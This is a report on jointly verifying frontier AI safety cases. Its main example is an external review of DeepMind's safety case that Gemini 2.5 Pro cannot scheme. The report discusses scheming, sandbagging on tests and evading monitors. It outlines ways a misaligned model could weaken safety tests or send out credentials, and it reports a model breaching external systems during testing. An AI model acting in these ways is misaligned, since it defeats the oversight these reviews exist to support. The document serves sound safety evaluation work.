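# How developers, regulators and third parties jointly verify AI safety cases before deployment

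## What is a safety case, and who takes part in checking it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades, often because regulators will not license an installation without an accepted case. Since about 2024, AI companies and governments have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models.

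An AI model's developer knows more about it than anyone outside the company but also earns money from releasing it, so it matters a lot who else checks the safety case. In joint verification, two or more of the developer, a third party and a government body check the same safety case, each with a defined task. A third party is a reviewer that is neither the developer nor the authority that approves the system. The government body may be a regulator, which has legal power to approve, restrict or penalise, or a state assessment body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests or evaluates systems and need not have power to approve them.

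### The parts of a safety case

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to offer a chat model to the public and has to consider whether it could help someone produce a dangerous toxin.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The model, as offered through the company's chat service, cannot give a person without laboratory training serious help in producing the toxin. |
| Sub-claim 1 | The model cannot supply know-how that such a person could not find elsewhere. |
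| Evidence for 1 | On 200 troubleshooting questions written by toxicologists, the model scores 31%. Chemistry students with a search engine score 34%. |
| Sub-claim 2 | The model does not make such a person better at using the know-how that is already public. |
| Evidence for 2 | In a trial of a harmless stand-in procedure, 4 of 30 volunteers with the model finish, against 3 of 30 with a search engine. |
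| Argument | Serious help would have to take one of these two forms, so if both sub-claims hold, the top claim follows. |
| Defeater | The model may have recognised the 200 questions as a test and answered below its ability. |

The top claim is limited to amateurs who use the chat service, so it excludes trained chemists and thieves who have copied the model and removed its safeguards.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The one in the table is that the model may have held back on the test questions, which would make 31% only a lower bound on its ability. The first sub-claim would then lose its support, and so would the top claim, because the argument needs both sub-claims. The developer might respond by training a copy of the model to do its best on such questions and rerunning the test. A reviewer can also build a counter-case,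 a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

The first formal safety cases appeared in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In most other industries at the time, firms showed that their plants were safe by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s damaged confidence in that approach, because a firm could obey every rule without working out what might go wrong at its own site. The British offshore oil industry adopted safety cases in 1992, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster.

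In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) described how the method might apply to AI models. The developer writes the case ahead of a major decision, a third party typically reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. A case needs arguments, evidence, a scope (the conditions under which it holds) and objectives (what "safe enough" means). In their example objective, risk becomes unacceptable at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They expected early cases to use looser objectives, such as showing that the model stays below certain capability thresholds. Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability, as in the toxin example, are called inability arguments,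 and they stop working once a model has that capability. The developer must then argue that safeguards hold or that the model can be trusted, and the methods for supporting those arguments are much less mature.

Buhl and colleagues give three reasons for using safety cases instead of precise rules: nobody yet knows which rules would make a frontier model safe, developers hold most of the expertise, and there are few enough developers, all fairly rich, for case-by-case review to be affordable. The drawbacks they list are that a regulator has to rely on judgement, different cases may get different treatment, and outsiders will struggle to see whether the regulator is doing its job when the documents are long, technical and partly secret.

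The paper describes three possible roles for third parties: supplying evidence for the case, answering particular questions for the reviewer (for example, by rerunning an evaluation), or reviewing the whole case. Outside involvement is not a condition for starting, however, and the paper outlines a version in which one company team writes the case, another reviews it and senior management makes the decision. It also concludes from other industries that errors and confirmation bias can badly affect safety cases when the review body is weak. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

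Safety cases are still an immature technique for AI. In the UK AI Security Institute article *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues admit that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. They name several open problems, including how to phrase the top claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

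### Five tasks to divide

The sequence of writer, reviewer and decider gives the reviewer two different jobs. Finding a flaw in an argument takes a careful reader with enough time, whereas checking a test result takes access to the model and sometimes a laboratory. The sequence also ends at approval, although Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep the case up to date afterwards. This makes five tasks: writing the case, reviewing its argument, checking its test results, deciding whether to approve it, and keeping it up to date.

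| Task | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the case | Setting out claims, argument and evidence for one system in one setting | The developer's safety staff, with outside testers supplying some of the evidence |
| Challenging the argument | Searching for defeaters; building a counter-case | A separate team in the company, a third party, or a regulator's own specialists |
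| Testing the evidence | Rerunning evaluations; checking data and methods | A third-party laboratory or a state assessment body |
| Deciding | Approving, refusing, or approving with conditions | Senior management or the board; a regulator where the law gives it the power |
| Watching whether the case stays true | Tracking its assumptions after approval and reopening it when one fails | The developer's monitoring staff, an outside evaluator with continuing access, or a regulator that receives incident reports |

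What a reviewer can check depends on their access to the model. Black-box access lets a reviewer see only the model's inputs and outputs, so they could rerun the 200 toxin questions. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internals, which would help them judge whether it recognised the questions as a test, since that is partly a matter of what happens inside it. Reviewers can find some defects without any access to the model. For example, any statistician could tell from the written case that thirty volunteers in each group are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the model.

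A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and sometimes its staff. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside teams "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI said it would follow. Because these evaluators stay after the review ends, they could both test the evidence for a safety case and check whether the case remains true.

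Whoever decides may approve a system that is not safe enough (a false approval) or reject one that is (a false rejection). Adding reviewers reduces false approvals only if the new reviewers catch flaws that the earlier ones missed. Reviewers have a shared blind spot when they all miss a kind of flaw for the same reason, for example because they all rely on the developer's own test questions.

OpenAI's September guidelines divide most of these tasks among people within a single company. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese business journalist 卜淑情, the training team prepares the safety case, and another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in it and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. Internal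 oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check that it holds up. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. A single veto guards against false approval better than a majority vote would, but everyone who holds one works for the company that wants the model trained.

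### Other kinds of check

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The 31% in the toxin example is one such result, and the safety case uses it as evidence. A developer can draw the wrong conclusion from excellent evaluations, so a reviewer has to judge whether 31% on those questions is good reason to believe the sub-claim, and whether the sub-claims together are good reason to believe the top claim.

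In an audit of company practice, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own policies. Most large AI developers have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. A company could follow its framework exactly and still release an unsafe model because the framework set a threshold too high. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the safety case to justify the framework too, by explaining why a model that complies with it poses no unacceptable risk.

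Certification is a formal statement that a product or company meets a published standard. One proposal for AI is that government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify that developers meet public safety standards. A developer can make a safety case even where there is no adequate standard to certify against, but its reviewer has to judge the reasoning afresh each time.

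Several developers also publish risk reports, which assess the risks of their models. A risk report may serve the same purpose as a safety case but lack its formal structure. The reviewer then has to identify the claims and the argument in the text before checking them.

### What counts as "before deployment"

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. A check that happens only before public release misses this period, when the models in use may be the strongest ones. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some unreleased models are far more capable than anything available to the public. The danger is better documented. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported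 that OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 after an unreleased model got into external systems during internal cyber testing. Since that happened in testing, even a check before internal deployment could have come too late.

OpenAI's own documents apply safety checks at different points. The risk processes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models deployed externally and only "in some cases internally". The September guidelines set a much earlier check by saying that structured safety documentation should be in place before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) continues. But they cover only that training, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, sets out three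 stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next. It says the company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" take part in those decisions, but doesn't require them to.

The term "deployment" can be vague even within a single safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Reviewers need to know which setting is meant because a model in a sealed research environment, one with access to company code and one on sale to the public have different users, tools and safeguards. Approval of a model for one setting is therefore not evidence that it is safe in the others.

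### A complaint from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the established method. In established practice, the case is developed alongside the system, from the first design until the operator retires it. In much of the AI literature, the developer writes it after the model is finished and argues only that tests found no problems. They contrast this with aerospace, where engineers trust a system because of the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument.

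They also find arguments missing where the method requires them. One published template puts test evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect the two. The toxin case would have the same gap if it put "31%" directly under its top claim. They warn of "paper safety", in which writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made.

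A narrower objection concerns the "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues had suggested that a regulator might read a third party's risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the risk case began as a replacement for the safety case, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. That history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that reading the two together would work badly for AI.

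The process they propose starts well before the safety case. The developer lists hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and removes those it can. It reduces the likelihood or severity of harm from the rest, and records each hazard and how it was handled in a hazard log. Some risk always remains, and a named owner has to accept it or pay for more work. One of their examples is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This knowledge comes from training data that is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds a further safeguard, and the owner takes responsibility for the remaining risk.

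Feakins and colleagues draw their safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming such arguments. The goal they argue for is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazards, weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment (a model that appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others). For each hazard, they give separate arguments for development, deployment and the period after deployment.

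The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who did tell developers to begin the case when they plan a training run and to revise it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that they touched on this point. The York diagram is itself a sketch with unfinished parts, and its creators accept that many quantitative methods from engineering may not work for AI. Extinction is particularly difficult to handle because, if risk is probability multiplied by severity, even a negligible chance of it outweighs everything else in the calculation. They cite the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an owner may stop reducing risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain, but they do not explain how to judge proportion when everyone could die.

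Their main point still holds despite these difficulties, and it means a reviewer should ask for more than the finished case. With only the finished case, a reviewer can test its logic and rerun its evaluations. To find out whether the developer noticed a hazard early and how it responded, the reviewer also needs the hazard log, the records of design decisions and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

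## How does a reviewer test a safety case?

In April 2026, researchers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI published a review of a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describes each step they took, which makes it a useful example of testing a case from outside. Six people each gave it about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They worked from public documents. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but there was little other contact. (Reviewers of some other companies' risk reports have had much more access to the developer.)

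### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind published the case in May 2025, in a paper by Phuong and colleagues called *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer does not share. As the reviewers describe it, the argument has two halves:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and the model would need as much of it as the most skilled humans have. Situational awareness is knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. A basic level would be enough.
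2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supports the stealth requirement by comparing the model with a company's employees. Ordinary oversight stops nearly all employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally good at hiding its actions to do such harm. As evidence that Gemini lacks this ability, DeepMind cites the model's poor results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

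DeepMind's safety case for Gemini is an inability argument, so DeepMind doesn't have to show that Gemini's aims are good. The reviewers thought the case was unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, and praised DeepMind for releasing the tests.

### The method: Assurance 2.0

The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, a member of the team, had created with the computer scientist John Rushby. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for each step of a safety argument to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. This often requires an extra premise, called a side claim. The toxin case, for example, assumed that serious help would have to take one of two forms. Without that assumption, both sub-claims could be true and the top claim false. Once the writer states the side claim, a reviewer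 can challenge it, perhaps by thinking of a third form of help.

According to Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the method has three stages. The developer builds a positive case, challengers look for defeaters and try to resolve them, and someone then decides whether the doubts that remain are acceptable. They also distinguish three types of defeater, which the toxin case can illustrate:

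- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as an amateur who has already made the toxin with the model's help.
- An undermining defeater concerns the quality of the evidence. Someone may have marked the 200 answers wrongly.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. The model may really have scored 31%, but only because it was holding back.

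Bloomfield and Rushby consider a safety case finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. Small doubts can remain if somebody has examined and accepted them.

### Establishing what the case is about

The reviewers first asked which decision the case was supposed to support, and they could not tell. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (DeepMind's public summary of the model) cites the case, which suggests that it had some role in the release. But DeepMind's safety framework, published later, describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so the case may have been either a justification for deployment or a piece of research.

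The top claim was also unclear. DeepMind's diagram states that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's abstract says only that it is "almost certainly incapable", and the text is specifically about harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the model's aims. But read literally, the claim also covers human misuse and other harms that DeepMind doesn't discuss in its argument.

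DeepMind did not define "severe harm". In a separate paper, it had said that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers replied that a developer still has to say what scale of harm its case covers. To continue the review, they supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based it on New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, and on a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. This was reasonable, but it meant they were testing a slightly different claim from DeepMind's.

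Next, the reviewers asked whether the "model" was the language model alone or also included the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They drew their own diagram of the likely system, with eleven components that included a memory store, safety monitors, logging and a human reviewer. They say that DeepMind tested only one of the eleven, the language model. This slightly overstates the gap, since the situational-awareness tests ran Gemini as an agent on a Linux computer. But those tests mostly lasted one session, and an agent with memory might learn about its surroundings gradually over many sessions.

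Besides the vagueness of "internal deployment", the reviewers found that the safety case had no clear expiry date. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but didn't specify a measurable sign that it no longer held. This worried the reviewers because planning and situational awareness also make a model more useful, so DeepMind would be working to improve them in the meantime.

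### Looking for other routes to harm

A reviewer who starts from the developer's list of dangers will tend to look where the developer looked. The reviewers therefore recommend working out independently how the system could cause harm and comparing the results afterwards. They developed four pathways:

- A misaligned model weakens safety systems that it helps to maintain. For example, it slightly loosens the scoring of a safety test, and months later a more dangerous successor passes.
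- Staff hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to oversee, even though the model is not misaligned.
- A misaligned model attacks directly through a series of steps that each look harmless.
- An employee gives the model too much access by mistake. In one scenario, a safety researcher runs an agent in a test environment with a privileged account and an open internet connection, and the agent sends credentials outside the company.

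They examined three scenarios of employee error. Stealth and situational awareness would help the model in all three but were not necessary. They rated these scenarios as moderately plausible, and the plausibility of sabotage of safety systems as low to moderate but rising. The ratings are a small group's judgement after brainstorming and are not based on data.

How much these pathways weaken DeepMind's case depends on which version of the top claim one reads. Over-reliance and employee error don require scheming, so they count against the broad claim in the diagram but not the narrower argument. The sabotage pathway counts against both. The reviewers argue that if a model writes code faster than anyone can check it, it doesn't need exceptional stealth to get a weakness through.

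The reviewers also used the pathways to decide how strict to be. They considered how bad the harm could be, how many people and systems were exposed to it, and whether anyone could control it once it began. They concluded that the case should meet the kind of standard applied to the most safety-critical parts of cars and aircraft.

### Checking the logic

Two reviewers then checked every step of the argument, taking half each, and afterwards criticised each other's work. They published a list of 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already named 10 of them, including the small, noisy human baselines in the stealth tests and the possibility that a model could act too fast for its overseers. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had acknowledged these 10 but neither resolved them nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

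Some of the new defeaters challenge the argument's central premise, that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its prompt, and one with situational awareness but little stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either defeater is right, it is not enough for DeepMind to show that Gemini lacks one of the two abilities. The reviewers recommended arguing that it lacks both.

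They also checked DeepMind's sources. DeepMind cited two works as evidence of expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of them, by Ngo and colleagues, also describes alignment failures that don't require it.

The best-known part of the review concerns the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counter-examples and emphasised two:

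- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimated loss of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Neither disaster required unusual skill at hiding things. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike disaster does meet the threshold, though, and one counter-example is enough to refute the claim as DeepMind worded it.

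Both cases were accidents, which limits what they can show about sabotage. Companies make enormous numbers of software changes, and these two happened to get through and do great damage, whereas a saboteur has to find such a change on purpose. DeepMind could fairly say that the examples show that ordinary controls sometimes fail, but not how often a scheming model could exploit the failures. But DeepMind had to supply the evidence for its own claim, and the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples behind it, only a short paragraph comparing models with employees.

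### Weighing the evidence

A test result can be consistent with a claim and still be poor evidence for it. Confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how evidence supports hypotheses, compares P(E|C), the chance of seeing evidence E if claim C is true, with P(E|not C), the chance of seeing E if C is false. The evidence supports the claim only if P(E|C) is larger, and the support is stronger when the gap is wider.

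Suppose C is "this model lacks dangerous stealth" and E is "the model failed a test of covering its tracks". A model without the skill will nearly always fail, so how strongly E supports C depends mainly on how often a model with the skill would fail too. The invented numbers below compare a good test with a poor one.

| | Good test | Poor test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing if the model lacks dangerous stealth | 0.95 | 0.95 |
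| Chance of failing if the model has dangerous stealth | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Ratio of the two | 9.5 | 1.58 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim measure (difference divided by sum) | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Belief that the model lacks dangerous stealth, starting from 50% | 90% | 61% |

The result is the same in both columns, but it is far less informative on the poor test. A capable model might fail the poor test because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or because the test also requires an unrelated skill.

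Bloomfield and Rushby advise against judging evidence only by how likely the claim is given that evidence. A reviewer who was 90% sure of the claim before the poor test would be 93% sure after it, and almost all of that confidence would come from the earlier belief.

Reviewers can also overstate the evidence by counting similar tests separately. If eleven poor tests were independent, their ratios would multiply to more than 150, which is strong evidence. But the reviewers found that nine of DeepMind's eleven situational-awareness tests all checked whether the model notices that it must edit a configuration file to finish its task. They counted about three distinct tests, and three poor tests have a combined ratio of only about 4. Even 4 is too high if the model may be sandbagging, because a model that holds back on one test will probably hold back on the others.

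The reviewers applied this reasoning to DeepMind's evidence but gave their results in words:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Gemini does worse than humans on those tests | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Gemini fails the situational-awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
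| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence was moderately good at showing how Gemini behaved on DeepMind's tests but weak at showing what it could do in deployment, which the safety case had to establish. Two of the stealth tests were informative. In one, the model had to carry out a subversive act and hide all traces of it, and in the other, it had to get forbidden content past an active monitor. A very stealthy model should have done better on both than Gemini did. A third test, of long-term rule-breaking, was less informative because a model could fail it through bad planning rather than a lack of stealth.

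In another of the stealth tests, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers call this result close to neutral in one place and weak evidence against DeepMind in another, so their verbal ratings are not very precise either.

### Why the reviewers gave no numbers

The reviewers said they didn't publish point estimates because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment. In the example above, the conclusion depends on whether a dangerous model would fail 10% or 60% of the time, and nobody has a set of known dangerous models on which to measure that. Readers could have mistaken a published guess for a measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numerical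 estimates in most cases.

Stephen Barrett, who led the review, had already tried to calculate confidence in a safety case for cyber misuse. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). A full case has many more components, which makes 95% harder to reach, although several independent arguments for the same claim could make it easier.

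The same team used 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing experts such as economists and policy analysts, to estimate the probability that particular defeaters were sound. Seven of the eight defeaters received estimates between 62% and 73%, and the results varied little when the team repeated the exercise. This shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that the estimates are right, because all 50 "experts" were the same model and could share its mistakes.

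Practitioners seem sceptical of such numbers too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and found that each could produce implausible results after small changes to its inventors' examples.

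One alternative is to count how many doubts, or "defeaters", have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure called Baconian probability, in which a case with 15 of its 20 defeaters resolved scores 15|20. This avoids invented probabilities but gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight.

The two reviewers who weighed DeepMind's evidence said the exercise made them examine it from different angles, though the outputs were not directly useful. They recommend the exercise if time permits.

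### Building counter-cases

A list of 20 defeaters doesn't show which ones matter most or how they relate to each other. The reviewers therefore built three counter-cases, each challenging something the whole safety case depended on.

*The tests cannot support the conclusion.* DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini might have been sandbagging but offered no way to rule it out. The reviewers consider this reasoning circular, because a model with some strategic awareness could hide it from the test. They add that the tests record only what a model does, so a model that understood its situation and chose not to act would get the same score as one that understood nothing. They also doubt that behavioural tests alone could ever be enough for a decision this serious.

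*The oversight may not be good enough.* DeepMind did not say who reviews the model's work, how fast they can intervene or who can shut the model down. The comparison with employees is also doubtful, because many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once and produce more work than people can read. If the model helps to write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of the model.

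*A reviewer needs to examine the developer as well as the product.* Aviation and the nuclear industry require evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls changes and whether its safety staff can resist commercial pressure. DeepMind updates its models between major releases, so a test result for one version may not hold for the next.

A counter-case is easier to build than a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to computer security, where an attacker needs only one vulnerability but the defender has to guard against all of them. They also warn that a team working entirely independently may produce objections with little relevance to the original argument. The counter-case about product testing nearly has this problem, since its objections are mostly that DeepMind should have written a different kind of document.

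### Judging the doubt that remains

At the last stage, a reviewer decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. The reviewers of DeepMind's case never fully reached this stage. DeepMind had said its case would hold in the near future despite the defeaters it listed, so the reviewers assumed it considered the risks acceptable. But it had not estimated those risks or defended accepting them. With so many defeaters unresolved, the reviewers thought an overall confidence rating would be meaningless. They concluded only that the case was incomplete, not that the model was unsafe.

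Whoever accepts the remaining doubts has to understand them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests that decision-makers write a short case for their own understanding, including a list of what they do not grasp and whether it matters. The decision-makers would support this case by showing that they can explain the safety argument, challenge it and predict what would follow if part of it failed. The paper applies this approach to a fictional robotics company that wants a frontier model to write its product code, using DeepMind's case and the April review as material. The team designed tests of understanding but has not yet given them to anyone. The paper also notes that such a company would need a safety case for the model it was buying, which frontier developers do not currently supply.

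### How good was the review?

The reviewers explicitly held the case to the standard of a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, some of their complaints are much weaker, because nobody expects a research paper to include a hazard log or numerical risk targets. Other complaints would still apply, because a research argument also needs to define its main term, limit its headline claim to what its reasoning supports, and provide evidence for its premises.

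Some objections reflect the reviewers' own method. They criticise DeepMind for arguing that the model lacks one ability *or* the other. The guidance for their notation, which Bloomfield co-wrote, discourages arguments of this form. But the form is logical, because if severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. The better objection is that severe harm may not require both.

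The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which is a good way to counter a developer's confirmation bias. But applying their own question about evidence to the review means asking how likely such a team would be to find serious gaps in a good safety case. For a frontier model in 2026, this is probably very likely, and the reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field. The overall verdict is therefore little help in judging whether DeepMind's case is worse than anyone else's. The specific findings, such as the duplicated tests, are more informative because a better case would not have had them.

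It is hard to tell how much the structured method contributed. Before starting it, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the later findings, plus a few points that the team never developed, such as the difference between being able to scheme and being inclined to. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more in this first reading. The structured work turned vague doubts into arguments that DeepMind could answer. But there was no comparison group, so nobody knows what six experienced people would have missed in a week without the method.

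The biggest weakness is that DeepMind and the reviewers didn't exchange arguments. The published review contains no response from DeepMind and doesn't record whether anyone there commented on the draft, though DeepMind may have answered elsewhere. A reply could have settled factual questions within days, such as what "internal deployment" meant. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early, asked for the missing documents and saved much of their time. The review came out about eleven months after the case, which DeepMind had claimed would hold for only four.

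### Re-checking and independent testing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, divides third-party assessments into three categories. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Robustness means testing the model with methods the third party chooses. Supplementation means adding staff or expertise to the developer's own assessment.

| Type of assessment | What the third party does | Main limitation |
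|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by replication | Reruns the developer's tests | Needs nearly the same model and full details of the original procedure |
| Confirmation by methodology review | Checks whether the tests measure what they should | Cannot catch mistakes in how the developer ran them |
| Confirmation by holistic review | Follows the reasoning from evidence to conclusion | Relies on documents, which describe how safeguards should work |
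| Robustness | Tests the model with different methods, including attempts to break its safeguards | Without technical standards, results are hard to compare |
| Supplementation | Designs specialist tests or adds capacity | Is not mainly a check on the developer's claims |

The April review combined a holistic review with a methodology review. The team went further by independently producing the risk pathways and the system diagram, but this analysis involved no testing. The reviewers do not list rerunning DeepMind's tests among their steps, although DeepMind had released them.

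Replication would have caught scoring errors or results that depended on the exact wording of a prompt, but it would not have resolved the most serious doubts about the case. If Gemini was sandbagging the first time, it might well do so again, and if the tests measured the wrong ability, so would a perfect replication. To find out whether Gemini could scheme in deployment, an independent team would have needed to design new tests, try to draw out hidden abilities, and run the model with the tools, memory and monitoring that DeepMind's staff used, a system the public documents did not describe.

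## What access do outside reviewers need, and what do AI developers give them?

The access a reviewer needs depends on the claim. A reviewer can confirm that a model is able to do something from its outputs alone, because one success is enough to show it. Most claims in a safety case are that something will not happen, which is harder to check. For instance, the model in the toxin example might fail the 200 questions only because its developer trained it to refuse them. To find out whether it could answer them, a reviewer needs a version without that training, and ideally permission to train it further on similar questions.

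| Claim in the safety case | Access needed to check it | Risk of having less |
|---|---|---|
| The model can perform a task | Outputs | Small, since one success is enough |
| The model cannot help someone make a toxin | A version without safeguards, with permission to train it further | Refusals hide what the model knows |
| Safeguards block dangerous requests | The complete product, with its filters and monitoring | The reviewer tests something that no customer uses |
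| Training did not reward deception | Training data, reward rules and saved earlier versions | The finished model carries no readable record of how it learned |
| The model has not misbehaved inside the company | Logs of internal use | Staged tests miss what happens in real work |
| The model has no hidden aims | Internals and training records, as well as tests and logs | A model that hides its aims passes the tests |
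| The company stops using a model when something goes wrong | Internal documents and interviews with staff | Practice differs from the written policy |

Some of this access is itself risky. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's November 2026 warning that a model running without its usual safeguards may probe beyond the test environment. The company had paused many evaluations that give models internet access.

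Documents and interviews can reveal things that testing would not. METR, a nonprofit that studies the danger of humans losing control of AI, has used both in reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a copy of Anthropic's February 2026 report with five passages that the public version leaves out. METR also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

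Access to unreleased models has grown too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR stated that, apart from any redactions disclosed in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether the missing information was important.

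### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an audit relies on the company's own claims.

| Level | What the auditor assumes | What the audit can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
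| AAL-1 | Much of the information from the company is accurate | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public material | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Little | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
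| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company deceive the auditor on an important matter | The same range, with serious deception ruled out | Not yet feasible |

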